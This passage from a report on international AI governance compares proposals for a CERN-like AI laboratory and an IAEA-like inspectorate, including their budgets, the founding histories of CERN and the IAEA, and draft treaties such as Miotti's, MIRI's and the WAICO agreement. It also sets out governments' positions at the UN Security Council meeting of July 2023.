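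Belfield compared this allied partnership with a project run by companies and one run by a single government. He ranked the allied version best for legitimacy, safety and peaceful relations, but worst for feasibility. He ranked a national project best for security because one government can impose strict rules on everyone involved. The rankings were his own judgments, and he noted that AI governance researchers had reached no consensus.

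The number of sites depends partly on how fast data can travel between them. Chips that train one large model must exchange data constantly, so delays between distant buildings can slow training. heise online's *Top researchers on the AI Act* reports that Jenia Jitsev, LAION's scientific director, said that with the technology of the time, a model of GPT-4's size required a powerful machine in one place. Bernhard Schölkopf, a German machine-learning researcher, doubted that EU countries would quickly agree on where to put it. He also wanted several large clusters so that one project could not occupy the only machine for months.

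A laboratory's researchers can work farther apart than its computer chips can. Hausenloy and colleagues conceded that researchers did not all have to move to one site and that a variety of groups would probably make faster progress. They considered a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each setting its own scientific direction, though this would make secrets harder to keep. Charlotte Stix had proposed a looser European design, in which a headquarters would coordinate affiliated laboratories that did most of the research.

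### Obtaining models and staff

Critics of a separate safety centre worried that it would draw safety researchers away from the companies building frontier models. Ho and colleagues took this concern seriously because researchers may understand a system better when they work beside the people making it, and because a company needs someone on site who can notice problems. They suggested giving company researchers second appointments or advisory roles at the centre.

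That would keep some expertise in both places, though a researcher employed by a company might find it awkward to publish an unwelcome result about its product. The centre could also enlarge the field by attracting people from outside it. Holger Hoos, an AI professor quoted by Chatham House, hoped a CERN for AI would be a "beacon" for talent from around the world. Whether new recruits would outnumber those leaving companies depends on pay, computing power and the quality of the work, none of which the 2023 proposals specified.

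Access to models is the more serious obstacle. A visiting researcher could copy a model's weights, imitate the model by collecting many of its answers, or learn how the company trained it. Companies would be reluctant to accept these risks, and a leak could also spread dangerous technology.

Ho and colleagues replied that much research does not require a full copy of the newest model. Researchers can develop tests for dangerous abilities by sending the model questions through an interface the company controls. Those who study a network's internal workings need the weights, but may be able to use an older model. The centre could also divide sensitive information among teams and review results before publication.

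These measures reduce the risk to companies without giving them a strong reason to cooperate. Leading developers had promised to open their models to selected outside researchers, but Chatham House questioned how much such promises would mean without regulation. It cited aerospace, where companies must share certain safety information. To get that kind of access, a safety centre would depend on national law, much as an inspectorate would.

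Belfield instead wanted to make the companies partners and let them profit. He estimated that buying them at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, and expected strong legal and political resistance if a government tried to take them without payment. MAGIC's founders would have faced similar resistance, since their ban would have ended the companies' most valuable research.

Companies with this much bargaining power might also dominate the laboratory. Chatham House saw some protection in CERN's Council, where each country has two delegates, one representing its government and one its scientists, but only one vote. This limits the power of any one state, but it would do less to restrain a company that could withhold its next model if it disliked the laboratory's findings.

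### What a CERN-sized budget would buy

Contributions to CERN for 2026 total about 1,276 million Swiss francs, or roughly $1.6 billion at an assumed rate of $1.25 to the franc.

Belfield estimated that GPT-4's training run cost between $10 million and $100 million, while LAION put it above $100 million. Belfield's estimate is amortized, so it includes the cost of the chips only for the part of their working life that the run used. He put the total cost of a frontier run in 2024 closer to $1 billion. The machine used for training typically costs about ten times as much as one run.

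Company spending has since grown much larger. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count published by Tom's Hardware after the companies' first-quarter results. Not all of that is for AI, but at that rate the four companies spend the equivalent of CERN's annual contributions in less than a day.

| Item | Cost | Years of CERN-sized contributions |
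|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's training run, amortized | $10–100 million (Belfield) | Less than 0.1 |
| Computing cluster for GPT-4 | $100 million–1 billion (Belfield) | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| LAION's facility with 100,000 chips | About $5 billion (LAION) | About 3 |
| Cluster for a GPT-6-generation model, forecast in 2024 | $10–100 billion (Belfield) | About 6 to 63 |
| Four companies' planned capital spending, 2026 | About $725 billion | About 450 |

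A safety centre would fit comfortably within a budget the size of CERN's. Employing 1,000 researchers and engineers at $500,000 each, including overheads, would cost $500 million a year. That would leave $1.1 billion for computing, enough for extensive testing and for experiments on older or smaller models.

LAION's facility would also have been affordable, though with less money to spare. Replacing the $5 billion machine every five years would cost $1 billion a year, leaving $600 million for electricity, buildings and staff. With H100s running at 40 percent of full speed, the facility could have repeated GPT-4's training run in about six days. But it would need about 158 years for the run of 2 × 10^29 operations that Belfield thought possible by 2030. A public laboratory with this budget could reach the frontier of 2023 but then quickly fall behind.

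Baldi pointed out that governments had paid for the James Webb Space Telescope and the Large Hadron Collider, which he estimated at around $10 billion each over their lifetimes. The comparison shows that states can finance expensive science, but not that they could afford the world's largest computing centre, because companies are competing to build bigger ones, which is not true of colliders. Scientists could still study AI and use it in their own fields with a smaller machine.

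MAGIC's cost would depend on whether countries obeyed its ban. If they all did, MAGIC's scientists would not have to keep pace with anyone and could begin with GPT-4-sized models for well under CERN's annual budget. The larger costs would be enforcement and the income that companies and countries gave up. If the ban failed, MAGIC would have to match the companies' spending or lose its lead.

Sastry and colleagues noted that if past trends continued, one state-of-the-art training run would cost about 2.2 percent of US economic output in 2032, similar to the annual cost of the Apollo program. They thought such spending would happen only if the returns were immense. No science budget could cover a joint frontier laboratory at that cost, which is why Belfield wanted funding from private investors as well as allied governments.

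### The European version

In July 2024, while seeking a second term as president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen promised a European AI Research Council. She said it would pool Europe's resources, "similar to the approach taken with CERN", as quoted by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. She wanted Europe to become a global leader in AI innovation, whereas Hogarth had wanted the world to slow AI development.

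In its detailed plan, *Building CERN for AI*, the think tank Centre for Future Generations argued that no single European government or company could afford to compete in large general-purpose models. It proposed starting with EU countries, their partners in the European Economic Area, and trusted outsiders such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Tiers of membership would let others join later without seeing the most sensitive technology. The laboratory would be a Joint Undertaking under Article 187 of the EU's treaty, so its founders could use existing EU law instead of negotiating a new convention as CERN's founders did.

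The plan answered several design questions that the 2023 calls had left open. Researchers would work at one main site, with one to five separate computing centres. Private companies could contribute money after rigorous screening and build on the public research. Two independent expert boards would advise on the laboratory's mission and how to expand and deploy its work, but the member countries would keep control.

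The plan's supporters gave two reasons for it that are hard to reconcile. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* argued that a publicly owned laboratory could avoid the dangerous competition between leading companies. It also warned that this might be Europe's last chance to catch up with developers in the United States and China. But a laboratory founded to catch up would face much of the same pressure to move fast as those companies.

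Belfield cited reports in 2024 that the Commission was considering €100 billion for AI research over five to seven years. That would have been €14 billion to €20 billion a year, at least ten times what CERN's members contribute. The Commission then pursued computing and research separately. In February 2025 von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and again invoked CERN. That November the Commission began piloting RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, with just over €100 million from the EU's research budget.

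The gigafactories resemble LAION's proposal in size, but they are public–private partnerships and their users don't have to publish their models. RAISE is closer to the scientific counterweight, because it links researchers and resources across Europe to advance AI and its use in science. The Centre for Future Generations urged the Commission to have RAISE develop general-purpose AI as well, because such systems were overtaking specialized ones in tasks such as translation and medical diagnosis.

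Like CERN, both programs pool public money for equipment or research that many institutions can use. But by late 2026, the EU still had no AI laboratory like CERN, with a permanent scientific staff and a council in which each member country has one vote. The pilot's entire budget was less than a tenth of what CERN's members contribute in a year.

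## Writing the founding agreement

The Centre for Future Generations could rely on EU law for its proposed laboratory, but no similar body of law covers both the United States and China. An inspectorate that included both countries would need a founding agreement, the treaty or statute that creates an international organization and sets its powers, membership, voting rules and budget.

### What the agreement has to settle

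A government will want to know who else can join, how many votes it gets, what the organization can demand of it and how much it will pay. The founders also have to decide where to base the organization, how many countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect, and how to treat countries that stay out. The founders of the IAEA and CERN answered these questions as follows.

| Point to settle | IAEA Statute (1956) | CERN Convention (1953) |
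|---|---|---|
| Members | Any state that the Board recommends and the General Conference approves | Twelve European founders; others by unanimous consent |
| Votes | One each in the General Conference; a smaller Board runs the agency | One each in the Council |
| Powers over members | Safeguards on projects it assists or that states submit | None over research elsewhere |
| Budget | Assessed contributions, plus voluntary ones | Contributions tied to national income |
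| Seat | Vienna, chosen after the text was finished | Geneva, chosen before the text was finished |
| Entry into force | 18 ratifications, including three of five named powers | Seven ratifications, covering 75 percent of contributions and including Switzerland |
| Non-members | No duties under the Statute | No duties; they may cooperate |

The IAEA's founders did not want an agency without the main nuclear powers, so its statute could not enter into force until three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States had ratified it. CERN's entry-into-force rule was meant to ensure that the laboratory had money and a site. An AI inspectorate would need a rule like the IAEA's, or it could begin work before any country that trains frontier models had joined.

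Countries would apply the agreement to companies through national law. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give the example of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States applied to its industry through a 1998 act of Congress. They also suggest that if an AI treaty required the US government to move privately owned chips into monitored buildings, the government could use its constitutional power to seize them, as long as it paid the owners.

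### How the IAEA got its statute

The first attempt at an international nuclear authority failed. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity with military potential, starting with uranium mines. Most of the plan came from a report that Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had overseen for the US government that spring. Baruch added that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation.

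The Soviet Union would not give up its veto. It also objected that the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, wanted countries to ban and destroy nuclear weapons first. On 30 December the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

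On 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers should contribute material to a common stock for peaceful use. David Fischer, who took part in the negotiations that followed, recalled in *Looking back* that Eisenhower had four main tasks in mind for the agency. The chief one was to reverse the arms race by drawing down American and Soviet stocks until neither country could launch a knock-out blow. When the agency opened in 1957, none of the four looked likely to be achieved soon, so the institution that Altman and Guterres admired in 2023 differs from the one Eisenhower proposed.

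The Soviet Union at first refused to discuss an agency without a pledge against using nuclear weapons. The United States went ahead with seven countries that had nuclear technology or uranium: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, France, Portugal and South Africa. In August 1955 it sent a draft statute to more than eighty governments. Brazil, Czechoslovakia, India and the Soviet Union then joined the drafting group, which reworked the text in Washington early in 1956.

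Much of the bargaining was over Board seats and safeguards. The drafters reserved seats for the countries with the most advanced nuclear technology and for uranium producers, which suited most of the negotiators. India objected that safeguards would fall on countries that needed help while the nuclear powers escaped them. The eventual compromise let a country that received help keep the plutonium it needed for peaceful work, under continuing safeguards, and required it to deposit only the excess with the agency.

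In October 1956 a conference in New York unanimously adopted the IAEA Statute, which is almost as long as the UN Charter, according to the University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History*. The Statute took effect on 29 July 1957. Bechhoefer (1959), in *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, thought the most significant thing about the negotiations was that they had succeeded.

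The inspections that people had in mind in 2023 came later. Under the Statute, the agency could inspect projects it assisted, but a country that built its own reactors did not have to accept inspections. The drafters also let the agency apply safeguards to any other arrangement between states if the parties asked. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from March 1970, relied on that provision, so nobody had to amend the Statute. In 1971 the Board approved the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements.

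### How CERN got its convention

On 9 December 1949 the French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a joint European research institution in a message to a conference in Lausanne. In June 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi persuaded UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural organization, to help Europeans set up regional laboratories. Pierre Auger of UNESCO and the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi turned the idea into a plan for a large accelerator.

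The opposition came mainly from other physicists. Niels Bohr in Copenhagen, Hendrik Kramers in the Netherlands and James Chadwick in Britain preferred to build on existing institutes rather than start with an expensive new machine. The British government was also slow to commit. The supporters compromised by putting the new organization's theoretical group at Bohr's institute in Copenhagen, while the accelerator went to Geneva.

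In February 1952 eleven governments signed a short agreement that created a provisional council. The council let them hire staff, choose the site and start designing accelerators while they were still negotiating the permanent convention. Britain did not sign the provisional agreement but joined the convention, which opened for signature on 1 July 1953 and took effect on 29 September 1954.

| Interval | Dates | Length |
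|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan to IAEA Statute in force | 14 June 1946 – 29 July 1957 | 11 years 1 month |
| Eisenhower's speech to adopted text | 8 December 1953 – 23 October 1956 | 2 years 10 months |
| Adopted text to Statute in force | 23 October 1956 – 29 July 1957 | 9 months |
| Statute in force to comprehensive safeguards model | July 1957 – 1971 | Nearly 14 years |
| De Broglie's proposal to CERN Convention open for signature | 9 December 1949 – 1 July 1953 | 3 years 7 months |
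| Convention open for signature to in force | 1 July 1953 – 29 September 1954 | 15 months |

The IAEA's statute came into force three years and almost eight months after Eisenhower proposed the agency in a speech. Counting from OpenAI's post of 22 May 2023, an AI agency that kept the same pace would open in January 2027, and a laboratory that kept CERN's pace would open in March 2028. It is therefore too early to call the 2023 proposals late. But governments had a draft statute for the IAEA twenty months after Eisenhower's speech. By January 2025, twenty months after OpenAI's post, no government had circulated a draft for either an AI inspectorate or a joint laboratory.

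### Four legal routes

The IAEA and CERN were each founded by a new treaty. A treaty can create binding duties, but only for countries that accept them, and each government usually needs its legislature's approval to join. *International AI Institutions* adds that American policy has been moving from treaties towards non-binding agreements.

A resolution of the UN General Assembly is quicker because it needs only a majority. The Assembly created a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI this way on 26 August 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel*). It approved the panel's forty members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against (Star Tribune, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*). The United States could not block the panel, but an Assembly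 resolution cannot make the United States admit inspectors.

Governments could instead give an existing body a new job. Maas and Villalobos mention proposals to add an AI coordinating committee to the G20 or to change the mandate of UNESCO's AI research centre. *International AI Institutions* also reports many proposals to extend the work of bodies such as ICAO and the International Telecommunication Union. The best precedent is the IAEA, which got its comprehensive safeguards work from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That worked because the agency already had inspectors, which no existing AI body has, and a statute that allowed it to take on the work.

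A few countries can also start an agency themselves and let others join later, as CERN's founders did. Belfield wanted allies to start his International AI Agency and back it with a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which only countries that complied with the agency's safeguards could import the best AI chips. This would give outsiders a strong reason to join as long as the founders control the supply of those chips. But the founders also write the rules, and countries that join later may resent that, as India did in 1956 even though it had a seat in the drafting group.

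These routes work well together. A small group could set up a provisional council, ask the General Assembly to endorse it, and add binding inspections by treaty once the methods work.

### What existed in spring 2023

Academics had been proposing international AI organizations for five years before Altman testified to the Senate. In 2018 Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith suggested an International Artificial Intelligence Organization that would begin as an informal forum for governments and develop non-binding standards. Their proposal included little on what governments should agree to.

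In 2019 Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed an intergovernmental panel on AI, among other measures, to a UN panel on digital cooperation. According to *International AI Institutions*, the proposed body would have measured and forecast progress in AI, published a structural assessment every three years, and answered urgent questions in shorter reports. A year later Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Kemp asked whether one central organization would govern AI better than many scattered ones. They found that a central body could have more authority and stop countries from picking the easiest forum, but might also be slow and hard to fix if its founders designed it badly.

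None of these three papers contained treaty articles that a diplomat could have proposed. They left open who would vote on what, how many countries would have to ratify the agreement and who would pay. When Maas and Villalobos reviewed the field later in 2023, they still listed the choice between consensus and majority voting as a question for future research, along with how to update an organization's mandate as AI changed.

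Diplomats already had one draft AI treaty, written by a committee of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organization with 46 member states. By January 2023 it had numbered articles on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it set no limits on AI training and created no inspectors. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) calls the finished convention the first binding international AI treaty. It opened for signature in September 2024, but in August 2026 Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, wrote that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it and none had ratified it.

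Anyone who wanted to act on OpenAI's May 2023 proposal would have had to draft the agreement from scratch. That November, Miotti (2023) wrote in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* that there had been few attempts to draft concrete proposals, despite "widespread interest" in international governance.

The few people who did write drafts mostly had no training for it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, published treaty language in 2025. Its staff admitted in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* that they were neither policymakers nor "well-versed in international law". They wrote it partly because members of Congress, among others, kept asking MIRI what specific proposals would help. In the 1950s, by contrast, the US government had its own lawyers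 and diplomats draft a statute for the IAEA, then asked other countries to comment on it.

Drafting a treaty's articles is not especially difficult. Miotti's treaty is only a few pages long and borrows freely from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a 2023 blueprint called the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation. The hard part is choosing between interests. A researcher can do this on paper, but only governments can put the choice into effect. The record suggests that in 2023 no government had told its diplomats which functions it wanted an AI agency to have, so they had nothing to draft. The drafters' own accounts are consistent with this inference.

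### Miotti's treaty

Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, proposed a fourteen-article Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence. Countries would ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 operations. Developers of systems above 10^21 would have to show that they followed rules on matters such as security, risk assessment and outside audits. Governments would report where they had large concentrations of chips, test emergency plans for halting a training run, and set up a hotline between leaders.

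The ban covers "possession and use" as well as development, and it makes no exception for existing systems. GPT-4 was well above the limit, so ratifying countries would have had to switch it off the day the treaty took effect. A government might conceivably accept a limit on future models, but this clause would have taken a popular product away from the public.

Miotti left the agency's design to the members, who under Article VI would negotiate in good faith to create it. The agency would then verify compliance, do its own research on controlling powerful AI and adjust the thresholds. It could also lift the moratorium if it found compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. Until the agency existed, an annual conference in Geneva would review the thresholds, but the draft has no voting rule for the conference and no budget.

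The treaty would take effect 60 days after any two countries ratified it. The two would not have to include the United States, China, or any country with an AI company. A member could leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, under a clause that closely follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Someone who had worked on the draft with Miotti published a forum post with the same title, asking others to help strengthen the draft and describe the compute limits in more detail.

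### MIRI's agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI's technical governance team published in November 2025, is far more detailed. The report is more than fifty pages long, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), and includes fifteen articles with commentary.

Scher and colleagues set the same numerical ceiling as Miotti, 10^24 operations, but Miotti counts 32-bit operations and they count 16-bit equivalents, so the two limits are not quite equal. They are more lenient about existing models, which people could keep using but could not train further with more than 10^23 operations. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the 10^24 ceiling.

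Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to move to a declared and monitored building within 120 days. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would reach 10^22 operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24, so a hobbyist with a few chips could not do much harm by breaking the rules.

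MIRI changed the voting rules while drafting the text. *Article III* of the version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* provides for a conference of all members that would set policy, adopt the budget and elect an executive council. The November version has no such conference. An Executive Council that begins with only the United States and China would appoint the director-general, set policy and pay the regular budget. It would act by consensus, and each member could veto the technical staff's decisions. The director-general could tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

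Scher and colleagues defend this as reflecting where power lies, and they expect other important countries to bargain for seats. They compare the Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that Board is far larger and decides most questions by majority.

The veto causes a more serious problem for inspections. A member that suspects a secret project can request a challenge inspection, and if the Council agrees by consensus, the suspected country has 24 hours to let inspectors in. The United States could therefore block an inspection in Nevada, and China could block one in Sichuan. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft was modeled, lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, which would have denied the great powers a veto over their own punishment. MIRI's draft avoids that dispute by giving both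 the United States and China a veto.

The paper relies instead on each country's own intelligence services. The technical staff would pass everything they learned to the US and Chinese governments, and each would judge the other's compliance. That might reassure those two governments, but a third country would have to trust them or gather its own intelligence.

Countries that stayed out would face the harshest terms in any of these drafts. Members would deny them AI chips and could impose sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that a facility was being used to develop superintelligence could sabotage or bomb it. Other members would agree not to treat this as aggression, but their agreement cannot remove an outsider's protection under the UN Charter. The drafters appeal to the right of self-defence, but most governments would probably disagree that this right covers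 an attack on a computer project that has not yet harmed anyone.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States, and they propose a similar arrangement.

They call their thresholds "best guess" figures and acknowledge that the definition of AI may be too broad. Annexes would still have to specify which chips count and how inspectors would monitor a training run. The Council's membership is open to negotiation. They expect governments to split the contents among several agreements, as happened with nuclear weapons.

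*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a milder treaty that would let development above a compute threshold continue under strict oversight. National AI safety institutes would jointly supervise audits and could pause projects with unacceptable risks. This avoids founding a new agency, but governments would first have to give their institutes powers that most institutes lack.

### The Shanghai agreement

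Governments have signed a founding agreement for a different kind of AI organization. On 26 July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global body for AI cooperation, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil and Serbia among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Others followed, including Vietnam and Iran on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and the total reached 38.

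WAICO deals only with civilian AI. According to Magliveras, its functions include matching supply with demand among members, training people, aligning technical standards and encouraging open-source AI. It is neither an IAEA nor a CERN. It has no compute threshold and no inspectors, which helps explain how China could get it signed so quickly.

Any state may apply to join, and each member has one vote in the Council. Members try to reach consensus and, if that fails, decide by two-thirds of those present and voting, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 of their votes would be enough. With the original 29 members, 20 would have to attend and 14 votes would be enough, although Magliveras puts the winning vote at 13.

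He worries more about the start, because the agreement needs only three ratifications. Two members could then form a quorum, and he warns that one vote might be enough to pass a decision. That could happen only if the other member abstained, since one vote out of two is less than two-thirds. But he is right that it would be odd for an organization of three members to set world standards.

| | Miotti, 2023 | Scher and colleagues, 2025 | WAICO, signed 2026 |
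|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | No voting rule | Consensus of the US and China, at first | Consensus, otherwise two-thirds |
| Training banned above | 10^24 operations | 10^24 operations | No limit |
| Training supervised above | 10^21 operations | 10^22 operations | No limit |
| Inspections | Left to later talks | Yes, but the Council can block challenge inspections | None |
| Budget | No provision | Paid by Council members | Paid by members, donors and projects |

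WAICO's members will pay according to the classes they already use in the Universal Postal Union, which has ten classes and an extra one for the poorest countries. The Council may also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments. Anna Sytnik, writing in *Kommersant* as a member of a Russian expert council on the BRICS countries, points out that the agreement doesn't limit any one donor's share or require a public register of gifts. It also doesn't provide for a permanent independent scientific body or compulsory arbitration. China could therefore end up paying for much of the organization, and little in the agreement would limit the influence it gained by doing so.

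China's foreign ministry said in November that China was the first country to ratify the agreement, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. Russia's government accepted it the same month, according to Vesti. Klerk.ru reported that the agreement would take effect on 26 November 2026, but it gave the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two. The Council will still have to write its rules of procedure, define its chairperson's role and set each member's contribution.

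## Getting governments to sponsor it

An AI agency needed at least one government to define its role, draft an agreement and persuade other countries to sign. The Security Council's meeting of 18 July 2023 is a good place to look for a sponsor, because all fifteen members, including the United States and China, spoke about AI there. The meeting took place five weeks after Guterres first said he liked the idea of an IAEA for AI.

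### Fifteen statements in one morning

Guterres told the UN Security Council meeting that "some Member States" had called for a new UN entity. None of the Council's fifteen members repeated the call, and Guterres is the only speaker in the verbatim record who mentions the IAEA.

| Member | Position | What its speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Albania | Rules | National and international safeguards, with clear lines of responsibility |
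| Brazil | Another forum | Long-term discussion in the General Assembly |
| China | Rules | Guiding principles, with the UN coordinating and each country keeping its own system |
| Ecuador | Rules | A legally binding international framework |
| France | Rules | Standards agreed through the UN, besides European rules |
| Gabon | Rules | A UN regulatory framework with "appropriate control mechanisms" |
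| Ghana | Another forum | Principles agreed by the whole UN membership |
| Japan | Another forum | Broad discussion at the UN, and the G7's Hiroshima process |
| Malta | Rules | A global agreement on common standards |
| Mozambique | Rules, on a condition | A treaty if credible evidence shows an existential risk |
| Russia | Opposed | No supranational oversight bodies |
| Switzerland | Rules | A common framework for governments, companies and researchers |
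| United Arab Emirates | Rules | Agreed rules soon, but not too many |
| United Kingdom | Another forum | Its own summit that autumn, and existing organizations |
| United States | Another forum | Voluntary guidelines, and a non-binding declaration on military AI |

By this count, no member backed an agency, nine backed rules or a treaty, five preferred another forum and one was opposed. Some of the labels are debatable. Ghana wanted principles as well as a different forum, and the United States welcomed more discussion in the Council but mostly described its own voluntary measures.

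Gabon came closest to asking for an agency. It wanted control mechanisms, which somebody would have to operate, and it wanted the UN to act as guarantor, but it did not propose an organization or mention inspectors. Ecuador was the only member to insist on a binding framework without conditions.

The UN's press summary, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, omits that Mozambique's support for a treaty was conditional. In the summary, Mozambique's deputy foreign minister notes "credible evidence" of a real risk and concludes that an agreement is therefore crucial.

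China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, supported a "central coordinating role" for the UN and wanted humanity to be able to "press the pause button at critical moments". He also wanted every country to be free to govern AI according to its own conditions. He accused "certain developed countries" of forming exclusive clubs and obstructing other countries' technology. He cited a Chinese policy paper from that February, which had promised to promote an "international mechanism" on AI security open to all countries, but he did not say what powers such an institution would have.

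Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, was the only speaker to reject an agency outright. He opposed supranational oversight bodies, said any agreement had to come from talks among sovereign equals, and thought experts would probably need years just to identify the risks. He also questioned whether the Security Council should be discussing AI.

Brazil also doubted that the Council was the right forum, but for a different reason. Its ambassador argued that AI was mostly a civilian technology, that the Council should not "overly securitize" it, and that the General Assembly, where every country has a seat, suited the subject better. Ghana's representative made much the same point and added that limiting AI would be hard without a global consensus.

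The members' silence about an agency is weak evidence of what they thought of the idea. Diplomats usually bring prepared statements to such meetings, so few could have responded to what Guterres had just said. Britain, which held the presidency that month, had also circulated a note with suggested questions. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence: High-level Briefing* (2023) lists three of them, which were about how members could promote safe development, how the UN could use AI in its own peace work, and how the Council could monitor emerging risks, not about whether the world needed a new organization.

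Still, the idea had been in the news since May, and a government that cared about it could have mentioned it. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, one of two outside experts who addressed the meeting, made a much smaller proposal, that the Council set up a working group on AI, but none of the fifteen members took that up either.

### Which states had asked

Guterres did not name the countries he had in mind. South Korea is the best candidate among those on the public record. Its president proposed an international organization for digital ethics on 21 June, four weeks before the Council met (Yoon, 2023, *Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the Paris Digital Vision Forum*). He wanted the UN to lead the effort and build a consensus.

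Yoon's organization would have differed from an IAEA for AI. It would have written rules on many subjects, including ownership of digital assets, access to data, and pay for those who develop it. Most of his speech was about fairness and freedom in the digital economy. He wanted governments to announce risks promptly and strictly punish violations, as a regulator might, but he said nothing about large training runs or access to companies' models.

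Yoon was also in Paris to promote South Korea's bid to hold the 2030 World Expo in Busan. AsiaNews' *Yoon proposes a body to develop digital rules* connected the proposal closely with the bid, which had technology for humanity as one of its themes. This doesn't show that Yoon was insincere, since governments often have mixed motives for sponsoring an institution. He kept repeating the proposal, and in a later speech, published by the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, he suggested that South Korea, the United States and Japan lead the discussion together, which would have made it awkward to approach China.

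Britain is the other possible sponsor, since the June press reports, repeated by Latin Opinion Baltimore, said that Sunak wanted an agency in London. But his foreign secretary, James Cleverly, did not mention the idea when he chaired the July meeting, which would have been an excellent occasion to raise it if the British government had seriously considered sponsoring a watchdog. Cleverly named eight existing forums and organizations as partners and promoted the planned summit.

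More support appeared in September, when national leaders gave their annual speeches to the General Assembly. More than twenty of them discussed AI, compared with three in 2017, according to the Associated Press article *Artificial intelligence is on the world's mind* (Peltz, 2023). The forum post *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI* collects the relevant passages, in which only three speakers clearly endorsed a new international organization.

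- South Korea again proposed a UN organization and planned to host a "Global AI Forum" to help create it.
- Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, offered to host "the future international artificial intelligence agency", as though somebody had already decided to found it.
- The Holy See, an observer at the UN and not a member, supported an organization that would help countries exchange scientific and technical information for peaceful uses.

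These three would have had trouble agreeing on what the agency should do. South Korea wanted a body to write rules and the Holy See wanted one to share knowledge. Sánchez did not describe the agency's work, but a country that wants to host the headquarters has a reason to support almost any agency. He had discussed AI with Guterres two days before his speech, according to the United Nations' *Readout of the Secretary-General's meeting* (2023), and also promised resources and expertise for the UN's technology envoy.

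Guterres had become more cautious. In July he wanted an entity that could administer agreed monitoring. In September he told the General Assembly that "some" had called for one that could provide "a source of information and expertise", and that the next step depended on member states.

The person who compiled the speeches saw "surprisingly strong support" for taking AI risk seriously, which fairly describes several of them. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, warned that machines might eventually control people, and Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, quoted the May statement on extinction. But neither proposed an agency, and the three speakers who did said little or nothing about those dangers.

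### What governments did instead

Most of the major governments' AI measures in 2023 came within a few weeks of one another that autumn.

| Government or group | Measure | Date | Binding? | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Company commitments | 21 July | No | Seven American companies at first |
| United States | Tighter chip export controls | 17 October | Yes | Sales to China and some other countries |
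| China | Global AI Governance Initiative | 18 October | No | Addressed to all countries |
| United States | Executive order | 30 October | Yes | Developers under American law |
| G7 | Hiroshima principles and code of conduct | 30 October | No | Developers of advanced AI, by invitation |
| United Kingdom | AI safety summit | 1–2 November | No | 28 countries and the EU |
| European Union | AI Act, political agreement | 9 December | Yes, once in force | Companies selling in the EU |

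The **United States** began with its own companies. Three days after the Security Council meeting, the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had promised to test new models before release, with outsiders doing some of the testing, and to protect their models' weights from theft. Several of the promises applied only to models more powerful than those already available, a limit similar to the one OpenAI had proposed for its international agency. Eight more companies joined in September.

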